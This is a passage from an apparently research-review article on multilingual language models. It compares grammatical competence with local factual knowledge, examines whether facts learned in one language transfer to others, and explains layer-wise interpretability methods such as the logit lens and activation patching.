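|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very large amount | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| Large amount | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| Moderate amount | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| Little or none | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

The drop is about 3 to 4 points in every group, but that is a larger share of the models' ability in languages with little text. Chen and Jumelet attribute this to post-training, which mostly uses widely spoken languages. After post-training, Gemma 4-31B went from right to wrong on 14.5% of the pairs and from wrong to right on only 2.9%. In the "many details" pair, for example, the base version correctly preferred "remain", but the post-trained version preferred "remains".

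Some of the loss may come from the test format. The researchers gave base models plain sentences but put the same sentences inside a conversation format for post-trained models, which may have distorted the probabilities. After post-training, Gemma 4-31B did better when asked directly than when scored by probability, which supports this suspicion.

| Model | Base, by probability | Base, asked | Post-trained, by probability | Post-trained, asked |
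|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4-31B | 85.6% | 84.4% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 80.9% | 54.5% | 79.2% | 57.3% |

When grammar is measured by the probabilities the models assign, the base versions of Gemma and Llama are only 5 points apart. When the same models are asked directly, Gemma scores 84% and Llama scores 55%, which is barely above chance. After post-training, Llama is 3 points ahead by probability but 25 points behind when asked. Llama's low scores on direct questions mostly reflect a failure to express the grammar it has learned, so a researcher who used only those questions would wrongly conclude that it had learned hardly any.

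Sentence probabilities can also be a misleading measure of grammatical knowledge. Gemma 3-27B chose correctly in 27 of the 28 sentence pairs in Apurinã, an Amazonian language with almost no text online, and even the smallest Gemma 3 model got 26. The models are unlikely to have learned Apurinã grammar. The correct forms may just be shorter or contain more common strings of letters. Scores in low-resource languages also vary with the text before the sentence. When Chen and Jumelet began with a short statement in the language being tested, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"), average accuracy rose by about 2 points, with the largest gains in languages with little text.

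### Llama's Hindi grammar is good

These results also weaken the first half of the double dissociation. On 1,447 Hindi pairs, the base version of Llama 3.1-8B was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.1% in German and 98.3% in English. In XNationQA, the closely related LLaMA-3-8B located 89% of monuments correctly in German but only 54% in Hindi.

Tanwar and colleagues used a post-trained model, whose grammar may be slightly worse. The pairs also test only whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject in number, person or gender, and a model can choose the right verb ending without knowing many Hindi words. But weak grammar is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap. More plausible causes are names in Devanagari, difficulty retrieving the facts from a Hindi question, and faulty scoring. XNationQA therefore does not show that models know India despite lacking formal competence in Hindi.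 A convincing example would need a language whose grammar the model has not mastered.

### Using a grammar and knowing facts about it

A model can also use a language's grammar correctly without being able to describe it. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge about languages with multiple-choice questions, such as whether a language has separate words for "hand" and "arm". The questions cover 2,660 languages and come from an atlas of 192 linguistic features.

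GPT-4o answered 36.7% of the questions correctly, averaged over features, and Gemma 3-27B answered 24.6%. Random guessing would have scored 23.4%, and always choosing the most common answer for each feature would have scored 53.9%. Models did better on languages with more digital resources. GPT-4o got 69.8% of the questions about English right but only 25.4% of those about Maricopa, an Indigenous language of Arizona.

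Both studies tested Gemma 3-27B. It chose the grammatical English sentence in about 96% of pairs after post-training, but answered only 39% of the questions about English correctly. Some of these questions depend on the atlas's own categories, such as whether English has an "average" or a "moderately large" number of consonants, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show ignorance of English. Still, this is a small-scale example of skill in a language without the corresponding facts. Because those facts are about languages, the result provides little evidence about whether a model knows a country.

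### Questions written from local sources

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of local culture directly. Native speakers wrote 1,064 open questions in 11 languages, using sources such as the French government's legal database, Japan's national library and regional forums. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural products, and each has one short answer. The researchers wanted facts that a model could not easily learn from English, and an audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

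They ran 21 models five times on every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, including its own, and agreed with human markers on 98% of a sample of 600. The main score is

*F* = 2*ca* / (*c* + *a*)

where *c* is the percentage of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the percentage correct among those the model attempted. For GPT-5.5, *c* was 55.1 and *a* was 56.1, giving an *F* of 55.6. The table gives *F* overall and in six of the languages.

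| Model | Overall | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 30.8 | 11.3 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro (high) | 44.3 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 39.8 | 55.7 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that multilingual fluency does not imply local knowledge, but they assumed the models were fluent and did not measure it. Doubao, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 in Chinese and 28 points lower in Thai. The gap in Thai may reflect weaker knowledge of Thailand or weaker Thai. The researchers also note that models rank differently on MSQA than on two older quizzes, one in English and one in Chinese. Those quizzes also test facts, so the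 differences show that a model's knowledge of one set of facts does not reliably predict its knowledge of another.

Claude Opus 4.7's very low Chinese and Thai scores are probably a poor measure of what it knows. It gave no definite answer to 38.8% of all questions, but was right on 64.5% of those it attempted, second only to Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6, which declined fewer questions, scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai. The scores are also hard to compare across languages, because the Japanese questions were harder than the Thai ones. While building the quiz, the researchers sent back for review any questions that three test models answered too reliably, which made the whole quiz harder.

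The clearest evidence in MSQA that a fluent model can lack local facts is that GPT-5.5, which writes excellent English, missed about two-fifths of the questions from English sources. Afolabi and colleagues' test gives a stronger example, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did far worse on Nigeria than on Britain and America even in English, Nigeria's official language.

People may not notice when a fluent answer is wrong. When the models tested in MSQA reported more than 90% confidence, most of them were right only 20–50% of the time. Nearly half of the wrong answers confused one custom, belief or symbol with another, so they could easily have sounded plausible.

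### What translation and web search added

To see whether English or web search would help, Chen and colleagues compared four ways of asking the questions.

| Question | Without search | With search |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the original language | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| Translated into English | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Translation helped almost as much as search, and using both helped no more than using either alone. Language therefore caused some of the failures, even though the questions concerned facts that English sources seldom record directly. Most failures remained in every condition.

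With search, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at about 18.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that search engines index local sources poorly and that models sometimes fail to use the search results, but their experiment does not separate these two problems. Each question came with a source, so researchers could give the model that page directly. A correct answer would show that the model can read the language well enough and had been unable to supply the fact from memory.

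### Grammar and facts in the same model

In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models in English on vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and separately on recalled facts. Factual scores rose about twice as fast with model size as language scores did. Qwen2.5-32B scored higher on language than OLMo-2-32B, a model of nearly the same size (76.9% against 71.0%), but lower on facts (42.9% against 57.8%). This is a double dissociation, although the language tests also required some reasoning and none of the tests concerned knowledge of a particular country.

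Basque is the closest comparison for a local language. In *Latxa*, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 further on Basque text and compared the resulting model with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Test in Basque | Latxa 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language certificate | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Long reading passages | 50.6% | 75.9% |
| Trivia | 62.5% | 73.1% |
| Public-service exams | 51.9% | 70.2% |

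Latxa did better than GPT-4 Turbo on the language certificate exam, which tests grammar, vocabulary and spelling, but worse on the public-service exams, which include questions about local law and services. GPT-4 Turbo also had a large lead on reading, so it may understand Basque better than Latxa even if it knows fewer of the rules.

Training on a language often also teaches local facts. In *BertaQA* (2024), a quiz about Basque and global topics, Latxa scored higher than Llama 2 on the Basque questions and lower on the global ones. However, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) found that versions of LLaMA adapted to Chinese improved their language skills without a matching gain on knowledge exams. N-ATLaS, the Nigeria-adapted model, was rated more fluent in Igbo than in Yorùbá, but its Igbo answers were less accurate.

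### An experiment that would test both halves

Researchers have yet to test the same models, in the same languages, on both grammar and matched questions about several countries. The grammar pairs cover only five of MSQA's 11 languages, and none are in Hausa, Igbo or Yorùbá. The evidence for a double dissociation, in which a model can be fluent in a country's language without knowing its facts or know the facts without being fluent, therefore comes from separate studies. That evidence is stronger for fluency without the facts.

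Ireland and Moldova would be promising countries to compare. English sources cover Ireland extensively, but the base version of Gemma 3-27B chose correctly in only 79% of the Irish pairs. It scored 98% in Romanian, Moldova's official language, but may know much less about Moldova. There are only 28 Irish pairs, so researchers would need to write more. They could then ask the same questions about both countries in English, and test comprehension with Irish and Romanian passages about invented towns, so prior knowledge wouldn't help.

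Even if the model knew more about Ireland than Moldova but handled Romanian better than Irish, the Irish language tests might be harder. To rule this out, researchers could train one copy of the model on Irish text that contains no facts about Ireland, and another on English text about Moldova. If the abilities are separable, the first copy should improve in Irish without learning more about either country, and the second should learn about Moldova without improving in Romanian. If both kinds of training raised language and knowledge scores equally, the case for separate abilities would be much weaker.

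## Does a fact learned in one language become available in another?

A model that learns about Moldova only from English text may or may not be able to answer questions about the country in Romanian. If it has a shared store of facts, it can use what it learns from an English passage in any language it handles. If it has separate stores, it can recall those facts only in English and has to learn them again from Romanian text. Researchers can test these hypotheses about the result of training by asking the model questions, without knowing where in the network a fact sits.

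The two hypotheses make different predictions only for facts that the training text contains in a single language. Suppose the text states only in German that Tobias Meister is the usual German voice of Brad Pitt. With a shared store, the model should answer correctly in Hindi almost as often as in German, falling short only when it misunderstands the Hindi question or cannot express the answer in Hindi. With separate stores, it should do no better in Hindi than a model trained without the German text. Both hypotheses predict correct answers about the capital of France in many languages, because the training text contains that fact in each of them.

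### Country facts in 13 languages

In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked 14 open-weight models which country a city, landmark, festival or public figure belongs to. The paper's collection of 10,000 facts consists of about 800 questions in 13 languages. Each language is paired with a country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Swahili with Kenya. Several models placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

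The researchers compared two error rates: *a*, when the query language matches the country, and *n*, when it does not. From these they calculated

recall = 3/2 × (1/(*a* + *n* + 1) − 1/3)

transfer = 2 × (1/(|*a* − *n*| + 1) − 1/2)

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The best model, Llama-3-70B, got 2.4% of matching questions and 9.9% of the others wrong, for a recall of 0.84 and a transfer of 0.86. Gemma-2-2B got 10.0% and 45.8% wrong, for a recall of 0.46 and a transfer of 0.47. A model that got everything wrong in every language would have a perfect transfer score, so Aggarwal and colleagues also combine the two measures into one.

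All 14 models did significantly better when the query language matched the country. Every language and every country appears in both the matched and mismatched groups, so a general weakness in Swahili or a lack of information about Kenya cannot easily explain the gap. But the query language can itself be a clue to the answer. Saudi Arabia is the only Arab country in the test, so a model with no information about Al Shashai could still answer correctly in Arabic by choosing the country it most associates with the language.

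Names also cause errors. In English, Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France, but in Hindi it confused Dijon with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil. More importantly, Dijon and Mumbai are mentioned in many languages, so a model may have learned about them separately in each language.

### Facts with an article in only one Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models would have learned mainly from one language. They chose articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia in July 2023. Google's Gemini wrote questions from these articles, and human annotators checked the questions and their translations. The final set has 384 open questions, each in 12 languages.

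The overall score is how often a model answers a question correctly in both the source language (the language of the article) and another language. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the other language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall score, 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, or slightly more, had transfer scores between 17% and 40%.

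Piratla, Jain and colleagues published scores for newer models in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025). The last column below is the share correct in both languages divided by the share correct in the source language.

| Model | Right in source language | Right in other languages | Right in both | Carried over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 76% |
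| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 29.0% | 72% |

The models answer too many questions correctly outside the source language for each language to have a fully separate store of facts, but they lose too many answers for all languages to share one store perfectly. Transfer also depends on the pair of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over only 23.5% of its correct answers from Portuguese to Japanese, but did much better between languages that use the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European ones. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026), a test in five languages, likewise shows that transfer depends strongly on how different the languages are and often works better in one direction than in the other.

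Few of the losses come from misunderstanding the question or failing to express the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly had trouble retrieving the fact from its weights. Its overall score rose from 34.5% to 94.3% when Goldman and colleagues gave it the original passage in its source language, along with a question in another language.

ECLeKTic's weakness is that nobody outside the developers knows what the models were trained on. Goldman and colleagues assume that a topic without a Hindi Wikipedia article hardly appears in Hindi text, but a model's training data could include a Hindi film site that mentions Tobias Meister. Some correct answers are hard to explain this way. Piratla and colleagues asked which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, in India, and the model they tested answered correctly in almost every language. They found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.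 Across the questions they checked, the number of languages in which a name appeared poorly predicted the number in which the model answered correctly.

### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled what the training text contained. They started with a model of 572 million weights trained on English text and code. They then trained copies of it on about 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Persian web text, mixing in some English to preserve what the model had already learned. Each copy received a different version of the Persian text.

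The researchers chose 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death (Princeton). Of these, 386 concern subjects known around the world and 114 subjects from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world. To test a fact, they completed the same Persian sentence with the correct answer and with each of four wrong ones, computed the probability the model assigned to each version, and averaged over five wordings. They counted the most probable answer as the model's choice, so random guessing would score 20%.

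In the hard set, the wrong options are similar to the correct answer. If the question asks for an Iranian's birthplace, they are other major Iranian cities. In the easy set, the wrong options are drawn at random from the answers to other questions of the same type, so a model can often answer correctly by matching a Persian-sounding name to the only Iranian city.

The researchers made four altered versions of the Persian text:

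- They removed sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as "Einstein" and "Princeton".
- They removed every sentence that named the subject, such as "Einstein".
- They replaced those sentences with neutral ones that contained the name but no relevant facts.
- As a control, they removed random sentences that named none of the subjects or answers.

The table gives Persian accuracy with the hard options. The transfer score covers only facts that the same model got right in English.

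| Persian training text | Text removed | All facts | Right in English (transfer score) | Wrong in English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without subject and answer together | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject only in neutral sentences | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
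| Without random sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The model kept much of its accuracy when only the sentences that state a fact were removed, probably because it could connect a name in one sentence with an answer in the next. Removing every mention of the subject lowered accuracy much further. Removing almost as much text at random made no real difference, so the loss did not come from having less text.

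The model whose Persian text never mentioned the subjects knew 258 of the 500 facts in English and got 103 of those right in Persian, a transfer score of 39.9%. The fair comparison is the English-only model's score of 27.5% on the facts it knew in English (it scored 26.0% on all facts). At that floor rate, the model without Persian mentions would have got about 71 right, so English knowledge seems to have supplied the Persian answers to roughly 32 facts.

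The complete Persian text raised the transfer score 32 points above the floor, and the text without the subjects raised it 12. So transfer from English accounted for a little under two-fifths of the gain, and the rest came from reading about the subjects in Persian. With easy options, the transfer score rose to 49.9%, but part of that is skill at matching names to regions.

### Why removal shows cause

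A model can get a transfer score without transferring any knowledge between languages. Oji and colleagues also trained a model on Persian text only. It had no English knowledge to carry over, yet its transfer score was 39.0%, almost the same as the 39.9% of the model that had learned in English and seen no Persian mention of the subjects. The Persian-only model had learned some facts from Persian text, and ECLeKTic scores don't distinguish this from transfer. In the removal experiment, the model that had learned in English could not have learned the facts from Persian sentences about their subjects, so its answers above the floor must mostly come from English.

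The model could also have failed this experiment even if it stored the fact in a form that any language can use. After removal, it had never seen "Einstein" in Persian script, so it may have been unable to connect the Persian spelling with the English name. Putting the names back in neutral sentences did not help, but those sentences did not link the two spellings either. Showing the two names side by side, without the facts, would test this explanation.

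### Facts that were never there to transfer

The transfer score was 25.0% for Persian-related facts and 41.5% for general facts. The Persian-related facts do not seem inherently harder, since the English-only model scored 29.2% on them and 27.4% on the general facts.

However, after the Persian training, the model got only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English, about what guessing would give. It answered 6 of those 24 correct facts correctly in Persian too. The model therefore had hardly any knowledge about Iran in English, and the numbers are too small to show that such knowledge transfers badly. The median Persian-related subject appeared about 284 times in the English training text, compared with 196,000 times for general subjects. In the Persian text, the two groups were about equally common.

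Across all subjects, transfer scores were near the floor for those with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46–51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even for subjects with 1 to 10 million mentions, the model trained on the complete Persian text did much better, at 82%. A model may therefore give famous facts in a second language but lack the regional facts that English text seldom records.

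### Can larger models share more?

The Persian experiment used one small model that learned English first and then Persian. Developers usually train much larger models on many languages at once, so the 39.9% is a poor guide to what a commercial model would score. In ECLeKTic, transfer scores for the open model Qwen 2.5 rose with size up to 14 billion weights, but a further fivefold increase added only about 7 points.

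Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, controlled the facts in models of two sizes, with 360 million and 7 billion weights. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", between 0 and 1,000 times in each of two languages. For questions in language A, they fitted the line

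accuracy = α + β<sub>A</sub>*N*<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>B</sub>*N*<sub>B</sub>

where *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of times the fact occurred in each language. The ratio β<sub>B</sub>/β<sub>A</sub> shows how much an occurrence in language B is worth compared with one in A. A perfectly shared store would give 100%, and completely separate stores 0%.

For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged 0.9% in the smaller model and 5.9% in the larger one. In the larger model, if 1,000 English occurrences raised accuracy in English by 50 points, 1,000 Arabic ones would add only about 3 points. The straight line is a rough fit, since accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, but the poor fit is very unlikely to produce a ratio this low if the languages shared facts substantially.

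Gaber and colleagues split English into two artificial languages to find out whether grammar or script was responsible. A model receives text as numbered tokens, so the researchers gave every English token a second number and used the new numbers in half of the text. The two languages had identical words and grammar, yet the ratio was effectively zero, at −2.6% in the smaller model and −1.5% in the larger one. Models did share facts when the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, which raised the ratio to 82.7%.

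They then replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent, keeping the Arabic word order. In the smaller model, this raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary, so that the languages shared tokens but the meanings no longer matched, the ratio was only 3.0%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep facts learned in one language from carrying over to another, but they cannot fully explain the gap between real languages, because most of it remained when the languages shared tokens.

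These results are close to the prediction of separate stores and far below what GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved on ECLeKTic. Some of the difference must come from facts the commercial models learned in several languages. But those models were also trained on much more text, and they could learn how the languages correspond from translated pages and pages that give a name in two scripts. Mixing Arabic words into English documents and vice versa raised the ratio only to 2.2% in Gaber and colleagues' small model, so mixed text alone may not be enough.

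### Scattered answers and biased answers

*Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes models' failure to use knowledge learned in one language when answering in another as a barrier. Piratla and colleagues argue that large models can usually overcome it, but with less certainty. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered in Hindi that Kreeda Bharti, the subject of a Hindi Wikipedia article, was established in 1992, but often gave another year in Hebrew.

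A single wrong answer can have either of two causes. The invented answers below show how two models might respond if someone asked each of them the Hebrew question five times.

| | Scattered model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1982, 1992, 1992, 1996, 1998 | 1970, 1972, 1972, 1972, 1974 |
| Average | 1992 | 1972 |
| Bias (average minus 1992) | 0 | −20 |
| Variance (average squared distance from the model's own average) | 30.4 | 1.6 |
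| Most common answer | 1992 | 1972 |

The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, or 30.4 for the scattered model and 401.6 for the biased one. The scattered model is wrong three times out of five, but its most common answer is correct. Asking the biased model more times still gives the wrong year.

For answers that are not numbers, Piratla and colleagues describe the probability of answer *i* as

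*P*(*i*) = exp(α*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ exp(α*s*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where *s* is the model's score for an answer and α determines how strongly it prefers high scores. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 2 and four wrong ones have a score of 0. If α is 2 in Hindi, the model gives the correct answer 93% of the time. If α is 0.5 in Hebrew, it does so only 40% of the time, but each wrong answer has a probability of just 15%, so the correct one is still the most common. A biased model would give a wrong answer the highest score.

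### What happens when researchers combine several answers

Piratla and colleagues asked five models each question ten times in every language. They converted the answers to ECLeKTic questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. They then compared the average embedding for the source language with the average for the other languages. As they included more answers, the averages moved closer together. For about 90% of the questions, the remaining distance was no greater than expected between correct answers in different languages. On a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within a question, the models' preferred options agreed in about 95% of cases.

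Models' answers also agreed more across languages when they were consistent in the source language, as the formula predicts. On questions that ask for a year, three of four models showed no statistically significant difference between the source and other languages after ten answers were combined. But there are only about 70 such questions, so a gap of several points could have gone unnoticed.

Two limitations weaken the 90% figure. Piratla and colleagues averaged the answers over all eleven other languages, which can hide a bias in each language. For example, if Hebrew answers centre on 1982 and Korean answers on 2002, their average is 1992. The figure also covers all questions, including ones the model got wrong in the source language. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in the source language and wrong in another in 19.7% of cases, so bias in 10% of the questions could account for about half of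 these cases.

Their published accuracies are better evidence for scatter. GPT-5 answered correctly only in the source language in 13.7% of cases and only in the other language in 7.7%. If each language had a separate store of facts, the second result should be rare, because the facts come from source-language articles. Scatter explains it easily, since a model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same question, whatever the language, will sometimes be right only in the other language. Like the one-way measure in INCLUDE-2.0, the transfer score leaves out these cases, so a model with a 65% chance of answering each question correctly in any language would score only 65%. Asking the source-language question twice would show how much of a loss comes from this inconsistency.

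In another test, the researchers added translations of the question in five other languages, none in the script of the source language. The share of questions answered correctly in both languages rose from 40.2% to 45.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. But for questions between Hebrew and Indonesian, or within either language, GPT-5's score fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. These samples are small, and Piratla and colleagues caution that their account may not apply to languages with little training text.

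### Which results fit which account

Scatter alone does not explain the results of the experiments with small models. Oji and colleagues and Gaber and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed options and took the most probable one as the model's answer, so no random draw could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When these models failed, they had given a wrong option the highest probability. Piratla and colleagues would class this as bias, which separate stores or a missing link between names would produce.

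Aggarwal and colleagues also avoided random draws, by having models always choose the most probable token. But this setting can give misleading answers when a model reasons before answering. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 1986 for Kreeda Bharti every time, while its ordinary answers averaged 1991.7. So when a model places the Saudi artist or politician correctly only in Arabic, the reason may be guessing, an unrecognised name or separate knowledge, and one answer per language is not enough to distinguish between them.

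Larger models seem to have access to many facts across languages, but changes in how names are written often interfere. When Piratla and colleagues kept names in their source-language spelling and put the rest of the question in another language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost when the names were converted too. Most of the loss evidently came from the names.

A weak link between languages could also cause the scatter, which Piratla and colleagues leave unexplained. If training on Hindi text raises the correct answer's score only slightly in Hebrew, that answer will be the most likely one, but the model will often give another. With even less transfer, a wrong answer will score highest, as in the Persian experiment. The two accounts would then describe different strengths of the same link.

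Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives a rough idea of how many facts it can't reach in the query language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, found that a single direct answer to an ECLeKTic question was right 38.4% of the time, but at least one of 13 reasoned attempts in the query language was right 71.6% of the time. When the model instead reasoned in a range of languages, at least one attempt was right for 79.3% of the questions. Switching languages added under 4 points for English questions (75.0% to 78.6%), but 14 for Korean (62.2% to 76.0%) and 16 for Japanese (63.8% to 80.2%). All these figures include lucky guesses, and reasoning in different languages probably produces a wider range of guesses. Even so, a single attempt in Korean appears to miss many facts that the model would give on another attempt in Korean,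 while other facts remain hard to reach in Korean however often one asks.

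## Where in the network is a fact stored, and where does the answer's language come in?

When a model gives a fact in English but not in Korean, its answers alone don't show whether it failed to find the fact or found it but failed to express it in Korean. With open-weight models, researchers can inspect the intermediate computations behind an answer and change them to see how the answer changes. Most of these experiments suggest that the middle layers represent facts in a form shared across languages, and that the model switches into the language of the question in the late layers. Their results differ on how many wrong answers come from that switch.

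### Layers and the running state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed series of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a correction and adds it to the list:

*h*<sub>*j*</sub> = *h*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(the lists for this token and all earlier ones)

Here the internal state *h*<sub>*j*</sub> is the list of numbers after layer *j*, and *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is the calculation that layer *j* performs. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The version with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token.

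Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's state can reflect the whole question. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it matches the last token's state, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The model stores a fact such as Kaziranga's location in its weights, which stay the same for every question. A state exists only while the model processes a particular text. Researchers mostly examine states, so their results show when a fact appears in the calculation but give only indirect evidence of which weights supplied it.

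### Reading a provisional answer from a middle layer

The state has the same length after every layer, so researchers can apply the model's final step early. For example, they can take the state after layer 20, use it to score every token in the vocabulary, and see which token the model would have produced if it had stopped there. This method is called the logit lens, after the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

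In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth to translate, such as "fleur". The model answered with the Chinese character for "flower", but its middle layers gave the English word. In the largest version, no token stood out in the first 40 of the 80 layers. The English word was more probable than the Chinese one from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill in a missing Chinese word.

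Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese only 0.13%. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English and back. By their measure, the middle states overlapped with the vocabulary only about a fifth as strongly as the vocabulary's tokens overlap with one another, so the logit lens does not show most of what a middle state contains.

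The lens also cannot show whether a word it reads from the state helps produce the answer. Testing this requires changing the state.

### Copying a state from one text into another

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts, copy a state from the first run into the same layer of the second, and let the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied state contained something the model uses.

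Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with translation in LLaMA-2-7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. In the first text, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in the second, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the first text into the second.

| Layer at which they copied the state | Most probable output |
|---|---|
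| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the copied state changed the language but not the concept. So by layer 12, the last token's state specified Italian but not yet the concept of a book.

Dumas and colleagues also averaged the states for one concept over several input languages and had the model translate the average. Translation improved, whereas the average should have been a useless mixture if the model represented "book" differently in each language. They found the same in six other models, including LLaMA-2-70B and Aya 23, a model built for many languages. This is good evidence that models share concepts such as books and lemons between languages, but a model could share those and still link Kaziranga to Assam only through the English spelling.

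In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) applied patching to facts in three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, which have between 3.7 and 9 billion weights. For example, they copied the last token's state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish sentence about the capital of Germany. When they did this at some layers, the model often named Germany's capital in English. The copied state had carried over the request for a capital and the choice of English, while the country still came from the Spanish sentence.

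Copying the state from a slightly earlier layer of XGLM or EuroLLM carried over only the request. For example, when the state from an English sentence about France's capital was copied into a Spanish sentence about France's official language, the model often gave the capital in Spanish. In these two models, the last token's state seems to encode first what the question asks for, then the output language, and finally the answer. In mT5, which processes the question in a separate part of the network, the first two appeared at about the same time.

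In both experiments, information about the output language reached the last token before the answer did. The two papers nevertheless describe opposite orders, because the language came first in translation but second in factual recall. A model that produces an English word halfway through its layers may already have the information that the answer should be in Spanish.

### Is there a place where the fact sits?

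Fierro and colleagues also used a related method, causal tracing, to look for the parts of the network that supply a fact. They added random noise to the subject's name, such as "France", which lowered the probability of the correct answer. They then restored the original values in one part of the network at a time. If the probability recovered, that part must have contributed to the answer.

In EuroLLM and mT5, restoring the feed-forward networks at the last token of the subject's name helped a great deal. In EuroLLM these networks were in the early layers, as earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 XL, an English model. XGLM showed no such early site, even in English. Feed-forward networks near the end also mattered in all three models, whereas in GPT-2 XL the late contribution came mainly from attention. The results don't point to a single location for a fact, and a part can matter because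 information passes through it, even if the model stores nothing there.

The analysis covers only facts that a model recalled correctly, so it describes how recall works when it succeeds. XGLM got 1,812 facts right in English but only 7 in Persian, a language missing from its training data, so Fierro and colleagues left Persian out of the XGLM results. They excluded Korean, Japanese and Hebrew by the same rule.

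### Kaziranga in Hindi, stage by stage

Together, these results suggest that a model answers a question such as "Which Indian state contains Kaziranga?" in three stages. None of the studies that traced factual questions included Hindi, so what follows is an extrapolation from other languages.

The name "Kaziranga", written in Devanagari, probably reaches the model as several short tokens. The early layers have to combine these into a representation of a park and identify a state as the kind of answer needed. The model then retrieves the answer, which the logit lens might show as "Assam" in a model trained mostly on English. The last layers have to convert the answer to Hindi, one token at a time.

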